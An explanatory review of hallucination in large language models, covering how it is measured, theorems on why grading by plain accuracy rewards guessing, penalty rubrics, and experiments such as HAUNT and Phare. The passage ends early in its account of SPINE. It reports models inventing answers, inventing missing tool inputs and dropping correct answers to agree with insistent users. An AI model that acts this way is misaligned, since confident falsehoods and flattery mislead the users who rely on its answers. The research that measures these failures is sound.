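# Hallucination under pressure in large language models, and whether truthfulness can be tuned separately from scale

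## What hallucination, pressure and truthfulness mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models, through products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. The answers are fluent whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a plausible statement from a model that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

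Developers have made models much better informed by increasing their scale, meaning the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Whether scale also makes a model more truthful, or whether truthfulness needs separate work, depends on how truthfulness is defined, because the word covers several abilities and a model can gain one without the others.

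### How a model produces text

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.05 (invented figures). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. No step in this basic procedure checks whether the answer is true.

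The probabilities come from the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training algorithms adjust these weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across huge quantities of text, and a mistake is a poor prediction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. The model learns many facts because they help it predict the text, but pretraining targets the truth only indirectly.

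Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Post-training can teach a model to write "I don't know" where pretraining alone would have produced a guess, but it can also teach the model to guess if the grader gives lucky guesses high scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and a shrinking share to model size alone.

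### Errors about the world and errors about documents

Some hallucinations contradict a document that the user supplied, and others contradict facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model writes in its summary that the regulator rejected it. The second is the claim that "the Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", which is false because there was never such an animal.

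A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, and a summary that silently corrects the article is true but unfaithful. So how often a model makes false claims is weak evidence of how often it departs from its source, and vice versa. Models that work from documents can also be tested with questions about something the documents do not mention. The share of such questions that a model answers anyway is its fabrication rate.

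Researchers use two pairs of terms to classify hallucinations, and the meaning of one pair has changed. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the input and the user's instructions. It also describes an older pair, in which an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source document and an "extrinsic" one adds something that can't be verified from it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), instead defines intrinsic errors as those that conflict with the input or lack support in it, and extrinsic errors as those inconsistent with the training data. If the summary of the Ebola article adds a price for the vaccine that the article never gives, the error is extrinsic under the older scheme but intrinsic under the *HalluLens* one. Rates of "intrinsic hallucination"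 are therefore comparable across papers only when the papers use the same scheme.

Papers disagree about whether every factual error counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* criticizes earlier surveys for conflating the two, and it does not count an answer as a hallucination merely because the world has changed since the model was trained. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that checking factuality requires an outside authority, whereas checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. On this view, a model with training data from 2024 that names the office-holder of 2024 has not hallucinated, even if voters have since replaced her and the user wanted the current name. The definition at the head of this section does count that false answer as a hallucination, mainly because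 most tests that compare released models do too.

### Three abilities under one word

Answering a factual question truthfully can require a model to know the answer, to abstain when it does not know, or to assert what it knows when a user pushes for a different answer. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it reliably gives the right one when a user asks plainly and neutrally.

This invented conversation shows each ability failing. A user asks a chatbot when Australia's federal parliament moved to Canberra, and the chatbot answers "1931". The right year is 1927, but the model gives 1931 every time, even when the question is worded neutrally, so its knowledge is wrong. The user then asks for the name of the doorkeeper at the first sitting, and the chatbot replies "Thomas Ashby". It would give a different name in a new conversation. It has no information about the doorkeeper and should have abstained.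 Last, the user asks which city is the capital, and the chatbot correctly answers "Canberra". The user writes, "No, I'm quite sure it's Sydney." The chatbot replies, "You're right, I apologise, the capital is Sydney." The model knew the answer, as its first reply showed, but did not keep to it when the user objected.

To the user, all three look like the same kind of confident falsehood. Repeating each question neutrally helps to tell them apart. The first error comes back unchanged, the second changes from one answer to the next, and the third disappears. OpenAI saw the second pattern when it asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none correct. But a model can also be consistently wrong because a misconception is common in its training text. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models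 Learn When to Abstain?* that detection methods relying on agreement between answers miss consistent, systematic errors.

The third ability is close to what researchers mean by honesty, which is not asserting what the model itself represents as false, whether or not its beliefs are correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It compares the model's beliefs with the facts to measure accuracy, and its statements with its beliefs to measure honesty. The chatbot that answered "1931" was inaccurate but, in this sense, honest. Better training data might correct that answer, but there is no obvious reason it would correct the one about Sydney.

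### Forms of pressure

Pressure here means anything in the prompt, conversation or scoring that makes a false answer more likely than it would be with a neutral question. It takes at least five forms.

- A false premise is something untrue that the question takes for granted. "Why did Australia's parliament move back to Melbourne in 1950?" invites a reason, and any reason concedes an event that never happened.
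- Repeated disagreement, as with the user who insisted on Sydney, tests for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy.
- An instruction can tell the model to assert something. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists variants, among them prompts that give the model the facts privately while encouraging a false account to the user, and half-written drafts that already contain falsehoods and need finishing.
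- A demand for brevity leaves little room to correct a premise or to explain a doubt.
- Scoring that gives nothing for abstention makes a guess worth more than an admission of ignorance.

Unlike the rest, the scoring is invisible to the user. It acts earlier, while developers train models and choose between them, and it can shape the answer even to a neutral question. The question about PGGB contained no false premise and nobody argued with the chatbots, yet all three invented an answer.

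A user who objects to an answer may be right, so a model that never changed its answers would also be flawed. Changing an answer counts against a model when the original answer was correct and the user merely insisted, without giving evidence.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The definitions of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score used here come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software, which models answer without documents or web access. The prompt requires brevity ("JUST the answer (no explanation)") but also states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when the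 question is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

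net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues called this score the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* renames it and keeps the formula, but drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version even though the models themselves have not changed.

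This invented example has three models, 100 questions and no partial answers. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 54. The third model abstains on every question.

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 54 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 0% |
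| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 6/60 = 10% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Net score | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 − 6 = 34 | 0 |
| Wrong, as share of all questions | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| Wrong, as share of questions answered | 30/90 = 33% | 6/46 = 13% | undefined |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts A twenty points ahead of B. But B is slightly ahead on net score, because A gives twenty more correct answers and twenty-four more wrong ones.

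The last two rows are included because other authors use the same words for different fractions. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI defines "rate of hallucination" as the share of all questions answered wrongly. Terven and colleagues report selective risk, the share of errors among the questions answered. Model A's hallucination rate is therefore 30%, 33% or 75%, depending on the fraction used. The choice also changes the results for real models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions for its model o4-mini, against 22%, 26% and 52% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's fraction gives hallucination rates of 75% and 26% for the two models, while the AA-Omniscience formula gives about 99% and 33%.

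A low hallucination rate proves little by itself, as the last column of the table shows. The model that never answers has a perfect rate but is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its net score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, though no real model came close to abstaining throughout. On a later edition of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B, but a model could have that rate whether it knew a lot or almost nothing. A high rate can mislead too. Few users would complain about a model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it gave a wrong answer every time it didn't give a right one.

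The counts also depend on how strict the grader is. The AA-Omniscience grader's instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect when the reference gives the software version as "1.5.0". They treat a reply as not attempted if it disclaims knowledge but mentions two possible names, one of them correct. Both rulings are defensible, but an answer marked wrong in the tables is not always made up.

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain why it cannot replace a hallucination rate. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates every time, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration.

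A model's score also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the net score, an answer with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score only when q is above one half. That threshold does not suit every use, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could do a great deal. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the net score might deduct only half a point per error, in which case A would beat B by 45 to 37. The two models tie when the deduction is five-sixths of a point. Terven and colleagues let the threshold vary. In their scheme a correct answer scores 1 − τ, an error scores −τ and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the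 chance of being right exceeds τ. With τ at 0.85, over the same 100 questions, A totals −16.5 and B totals 0.9, so A would have done better to abstain on every question and score zero. At the other extreme, plain accuracy deducts nothing for errors.

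## Mathematical arguments about why models guess

Most influential benchmarks grade models by plain accuracy. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that this is why models still guess after post-training. They presented this argument in the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026. A theorem about pretraining in the same paper implies that a model that fits its training text well will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true.

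### From judging statements to producing them

The theorem is based on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model's probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones, some of what it generates will be false.

To make this precise, take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The training text contains only valid ones. Now build a test of judgement, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. The language model itself serves as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/E, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise the verdict is "invalid". The bound is:

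err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- m is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges.
- V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for most factual questions, since a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in the training distribution.

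If each statement is an answer to a question, V becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and E the smallest number of wrong ones.

The proof has two cases, one for each way to misjudge a statement. In the first, an error is above the threshold. It makes up at most 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. In the second, the model underrates a valid statement, which falls below the threshold. A calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones can have at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, so the rest goes to errors.

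Suppose a user asks for a stranger's birthday and the model, having no information, gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the verdict is always "invalid". This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

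Now suppose the training text always gives the date, but the model always replies "I don't know", which counts as valid. The model still misjudges the true date, so m is still 1/2, but it never makes an error. It puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never contains, so δ rises to 1. The right-hand side of the bound is then negative, so the bound holds for any error rate.

The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining gives a reason to expect this. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If a model gives 70% of its probability to statements above the threshold, but those statements make up only 60% of the text, then scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would lower the loss. OpenAI shows that the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ under this adjustment,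 which is 0.1 here. As long as δ is not zero, training can still lower the loss with this simple adjustment, provided the model is flexible enough to make it.

This kind of calibration is easy to achieve, because a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero even though it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. There is also some evidence that real models have it after pretraining. The OpenAI paper reprints results showing that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training then reduced both hallucination and calibration. The theorem therefore mainly concerns base models, which have only been pretrained.

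### Facts that appear once in the training data

Base models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text, but birthdays follow no such patterns. OpenAI compares predicting them to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, a task at which any algorithm would fail, however advanced.

For facts like these, the paper replaces m with the singleton rate, sr, which researchers can calculate from the training data. It is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the data, divided by N, the total number of training examples. Examples with the response "I don't know" count towards N but not as answers.

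In an invented collection of 100 million statements about birthdays, Einstein's birthday appears thousands of times, while 20 million statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is the share of statements that are these single mentions, which here is 20%. The share of people who appear only once could be much higher.

The share of a sample made up of items that occur only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In the example, about a fifth of further birthday statements will therefore concern someone whose birthday is not in the training data. The model's guess about such a person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

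With at least 99% probability, any learning algorithm satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For the 100 million statements, with δ at zero, this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. OpenAI also proves that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate would here be at most about 20.1%, so the two bounds are close. The lower bound is only useful with a lot of data. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, which makes the bound negative.

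In the proof, the errors occur on people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. A model can memorise a date from a single obituary, as the algorithm in the second result does. OpenAI summarises the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A reader could misread this as saying that the model gets the once-mentioned people wrong.

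*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result that left out questions and abstentions. The newer version includes both but still makes the strong assumption that each answer is random and independent of all the others. This assumption suits birthdays much better than native languages, because a person's name often gives a clue to their language, and a model that picks up such clues can make fewer errors than the bound implies. Most of the newer paper's other simplifications make the bound too low, if anything. For instance, real training text contains falsehoods and states the same fact in many ways.

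### Model size and training data in the bounds

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters. Size comes in indirectly, through what a model is able to represent.

| Quantity | What it measures | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share of statements misjudged | The trained model, and so both its design and its data |
| opt | Lowest misjudgement rate that any setting of the weights could reach | The model family, including its architecture and size |
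| δ | Miscalibration at one threshold | The training objective, if the model is flexible enough |
| V/E | Valid answers relative to wrong ones | The kind of question |
| sr and N | Facts seen once, and number of examples | The training data |

Since m can never be lower than opt, a model family that cannot represent a distinction has a minimum error rate however long training continues. OpenAI illustrates this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end in "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time on an even mixture of the two. A model that uses the whole sentence can distinguish them by the pronoun.

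Newer models can have a similar weakness. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. OpenAI assumes that both models had similar training text, so it attributes the difference to the model rather than the data.

No architecture can recover a stranger's birthday that the training data do not contain. A larger model may still make fewer errors than a smaller one that failed to memorise some of the dates in the data. But once a calibrated model has memorised everything in the data, adding parameters does not help it with unseen facts. OpenAI gives the even harder case of decrypting a message under a secure cipher, where a calibrated model that answers will nearly always be wrong unless it can break the cipher.

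More data can help, but how much depends on what the new documents contain. The singleton rate falls if they repeat known facts, but it may hardly change if they introduce as many new people as repeat mentions. Copying existing documents would lower the count of singletons without teaching the model anything about people absent from the training data. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the examples are independent draws. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, prefer to work with once-seen facts and calibration because experimenters can observe and change them through the training data, which is harder to do with m.

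Larger models are not necessarily better at abstaining, either. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This argument concerns what is possible and does not predict that small models will abstain more often.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guesses

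Post-training could teach a base model to abstain on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The paper's explanation of why this has only partly happened starts with how answers are scored. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with probability q of being right therefore never scores less than an abstention, and scores more on average whenever q is above zero. For example, a model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers can expect about 10 points despite giving about 3,640 wrong answers, while a model that admits ignorance each time gets 0.

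OpenAI calls the proof trivial, and its practical importance depends on how many tests grade this way. Of ten influential benchmarks that the company reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair software. The exception was WildBench, where another model grades replies to real user requests out of ten. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair reply containing hallucinations could score.

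OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They contribute indirectly, because developers want high scores and choose training methods accordingly. That is plausible, but the mathematics shows only which behaviour would score best, not how a trained model will behave. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and his co-authors name both a lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest response differs.

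### Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

Deducting points for errors removes the advantage of guessing. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −k. An answer with probability q of being right then scores, on average:

q − k(1 − q)

This is above zero when q > k/(1 + k). If an examiner wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t, the penalty has to satisfy t = k/(1 + k), and solving for k gives:

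k = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. A negative number means that abstaining would be better.

| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The net score on AA-Omniscience is the case where t is 0.5. Terven and colleagues' scheme is equivalent to this one, since dividing their scores by 1 − τ gives the scores here. Some training methods use similar formulas as rewards.

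In SimpleQA results reported by OpenAI, a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of two models. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the scores per hundred questions are 24 − 75k for the older o4-mini and 22 − 26k for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but the newer one scores higher once k exceeds about 0.04. Per hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right.

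With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the totals are −51 and −4, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher than both. By that standard, even the newer model guessed too often. The comparison also doesn't show that a change in grading caused the improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Open rubrics

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers. OpenAI mentions Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, which told candidates how errors would be scored. It proposes that the instructions for each question given to a language model also state the penalty for errors. The Nature version calls this an "open rubric". Earlier research on hallucination had mostly not stated penalties in the instructions. The sample wording in the 2025 paper begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points for right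 answers, errors and abstentions.

No imperfect model is best at every threshold when the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, because a model suited to one threshold will abstain too often or too rarely at another. If the instructions state the penalty, a model can do best at any threshold t by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining otherwise. OpenAI calls this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check for it by changing t and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong, without asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate.

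OpenAI also wants to add such rubrics to established tests like SWE-bench rather than build more hallucination tests. It reasons that a few specialised tests will have little influence on developers while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Accuracy grading also rewards guessing by models with web search whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The Nature version adds a case study of four frontier models. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code, the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to the models under different instructions about abstention. They graded the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt and tested for statistical significance by repeated resampling. Because the instructions vary but the training does not, the study can test whether a finished model abstains more when the instructions call for it, but not whether accuracy grading made the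 model guess in the first place.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", suggests that hallucination is inevitable, but the theorem applies only to calibrated models. OpenAI describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This does not contradict the theorem, since the system would imitate its training text very poorly and its miscalibration, δ, would be large. Vempala said in his talk on the OpenAI paper that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

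Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion with a diagonal argument. They pair each successive state of a model during training with a question, and define the correct answer to that question as something other than what that state outputs. Every state therefore gets at least one question wrong or, in a stronger version of the proof, infinitely many. The argument works for any computable model, regardless of its size or data.

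This proof constructs a "truth" specifically to make the model wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong about Australian history. It also requires questions for which abstaining counts as a failure. The version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) counts any output outside the set of acceptable answers as a hallucination. If that set always included "I don't know", a model that said nothing else would never hallucinate.

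Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its practical relevance, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, infinitely many possible prompts are longer than a million characters, but users may hardly ever write one. The researchers prove that with suitable algorithms and enough good data, the probability of hallucination can come as close to zero as desired. This is compatible with the 20% in the birthday example, because if the stock of facts is fixed, the unseen share shrinks as examples accumulate. However, "enough" data may be far more than anyone has.

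Abstention has its own limit. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong if it may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". For a formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program can avoid errors by abstaining more, but then it must leave some provable or refutable statements unanswered. This obstacle disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

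A model can therefore avoid all hallucination, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. The penalty scheme does not require this. With t at 0.9, a perfectly calibrated model would still answer when it was 95% confident, and one in twenty of those answers would be wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the use.

### Errors about facts the model knows

The arguments so far apply to questions whose answers the model lacks. They do not explain why a chatbot that can correctly name Australia's capital would switch to Sydney when a user insists. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99% to Canberra and 1% to Sydney. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, repeating "Canberra" scores 0.9 on average and "Sydney" scores about −8.9. Plain accuracy also favours Canberra, by 0.99 to 0.01. A model trained only to do well on such tests should therefore keep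 its answer.

The pretraining theorem doesn't fill the gap, because it assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. A conversation with an insistent user may look quite different. OpenAI lists unusual prompts as another source of error, with the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", but derives no separate bound for them. It also lists falsehoods in the training text, which can make a model confidently repeat a common misconception.

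A better candidate is a grader that rewards something other than truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) distinguishes the statistical explanation of hallucination from one based on alignment, in which post-training rewards the answers that human raters like. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If training rewards agreement more than accuracy, "Sydney" can score higher even when the model represents it as false. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance, so commercial incentives could also favor confident falsehoods. Penalties for wrong answers would counteract this only if the grader checked the facts and the tests included users who insist on something false.

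## Experiments that put models under conversational pressure

A model that gives a false answer under pressure may be unable to answer correctly, or the pressure may have changed its answer from a correct one. Asking the same question neutrally helps to show which. Most experiments on conversational pressure include some such comparison, with varying care.

### False premises about films and novels

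In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) chatted with GPT about the film *Good Will Hunting* and then asked about a scene that mentions Hitler. The film has no such scene, but GPT described one in convincing detail.

The researchers then asked twelve models the same question about 1,000 of the top-rated films on IMDb. In a second message, they insisted that they meant a scene with an explicit reference to Hitler. On average, the models confirmed such a scene for 41% of films after the first message and for 53% after both. A search of scripts and subtitles found a spoken reference in only 11.6% of the films.

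Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene for 9.2% of films, close to the true share, but often for the wrong films. The researchers' figures imply that about 34 of its 92 confirmations were correct and that it missed about 80 films with a real reference. DeepSeek Reasoner confirmed 96% of the real references, but only because it confirmed a scene for 77% of all films. A low rate of agreement can therefore come from a tendency to answer no as well as from knowledge of the films.

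The Hitler question is also hard to answer from knowledge, because a model can know a plot well and still be unable to rule out one word in two hours of dialogue. The main experiment, HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial), reduces this problem by using false claims that the model itself wrote. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel.
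2. The model judges the statements without seeing which it had labelled true, and may answer "I don't know".
3. A user tells the model that the two false events are favourite scenes.

Dutta and colleagues ran these steps on five models, using the 1,000 films and the 1,000 most downloaded novels from the free e-book library Project Gutenberg. The first two columns of results exclude "I don't know" answers.

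| Model | Own film statements judged correctly | Own novel statements judged correctly | Hitler scene confirmed after one message / two | Own false film scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 7.8% / 9.2% | very few |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 34.1% / 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 97.4% | 46.1% / 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 92.6% | 50.0% / 55.7% | 58.7% |
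| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 91.5% | 58.5% / 77.3% | 64.6% |

Gemini and DeepSeek judged more than 90% of their own statements correctly, yet they accepted most of the false scenes when a user called them favourites. For most of the accepted scenes, the model had labelled the event false both when writing it and when judging it, which suggests that it abandoned what it knew. In one conversation, the user named an invented scene from the Bollywood film *3 Idiots* in which the hero takes a scholarship abroad straight after graduating. Gemini called it a "fantastic choice" and explained why it was so satisfying.

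GPT-5 accepted 13% of its own false scenes but confirmed a Hitler scene for 68% of films. One explanation is that a model rejects a premise more readily when it has a specific fact that contradicts it. With the novels, Gemini and DeepSeek again gave in most often, and Claude did even better than with the films. In a small additional test on 162 of the most cited research papers, the models resisted false claims well.

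Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, says in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* that models can "internally recognize" a falsehood and still affirm it. HAUNT gives only indirect evidence of this, because it compares outputs and doesn't examine the network. It also has no independent answer key. If a supposedly false scene is actually in the film, a model that agrees with the user has corrected its own mistake, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such cases from sycophancy. The situation is fairly natural, since people do misremember films, though few would name two invented scenes in a row.

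### Confident phrasing and requests for brevity

A few words in a prompt can have a similar effect. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One part presents false or controversial claims, such as conspiracy theories and medical misconceptions, in three tones. An unsure user asks whether the claim might be true, a confident one mentions that a lot of people accept it, and a very confident one declares a firm personal belief in it. A reply passes if it rejects the claim or expresses uncertainty, as judged by a vote of three other models.

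The user's tone had a statistically significant effect on accuracy for 10 of the 17 models, with more confident phrasing lowering it by up to 15%. The researchers tested each claim in all three tones, so lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the drop. A model that had never heard of the misconception should do equally badly in every tone.

Another part of Phare tests how requests for brevity affect models' answers. Some of its questions come from satirical websites. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. A model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni. The researchers asked such questions under different system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Some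 were neutral and others asked for short answers. The difference was significant for 11 of the 17 models, and the short-answer prompts lowered performance by up to 20%.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room to explain a correction. This is probably only part of the reason, since "None, that story is satire" is also short. Asking for only a few words may also make it look as if the expected reply is just a country name.

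The effects varied a lot between models. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini among those that brevity affected most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed largely stable. Confident users had the most influence on GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma 3 27B. The site describes these as smaller models, but they also differ from the more resistant ones in developer and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

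Phare's test may be the closest of these to everyday use, because developers ask for short answers to save money and time, and people often state their beliefs with confidence. Its brevity result also matters for other benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, which instructs models to give just the answer. That instruction could raise their hallucination rates somewhat, although AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and Phare's brevity result concerns resistance to misinformation.

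Phare's tool tests also include a case where the model cannot know the answer. In these tests, a model has to fill in the inputs for another program, such as a restaurant search. When the user's request left out a necessary detail, models tended to invent it instead of holding back the search. Leaving out a detail reduced accuracy more than any other change the researchers made to the requests. This is a failure to abstain, because the model had no correct value to abandon.

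### Users who keep objecting

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a mistaken user who keeps arguing. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, opening with a question that contained a false premise and then arguing for that premise until the model under test gave in or the conversation reached 25 turns. Each objection responded to the model's last reply and used one of 24 tactics, including appeals to emotion, appeals to popular belief and plain disagreement.
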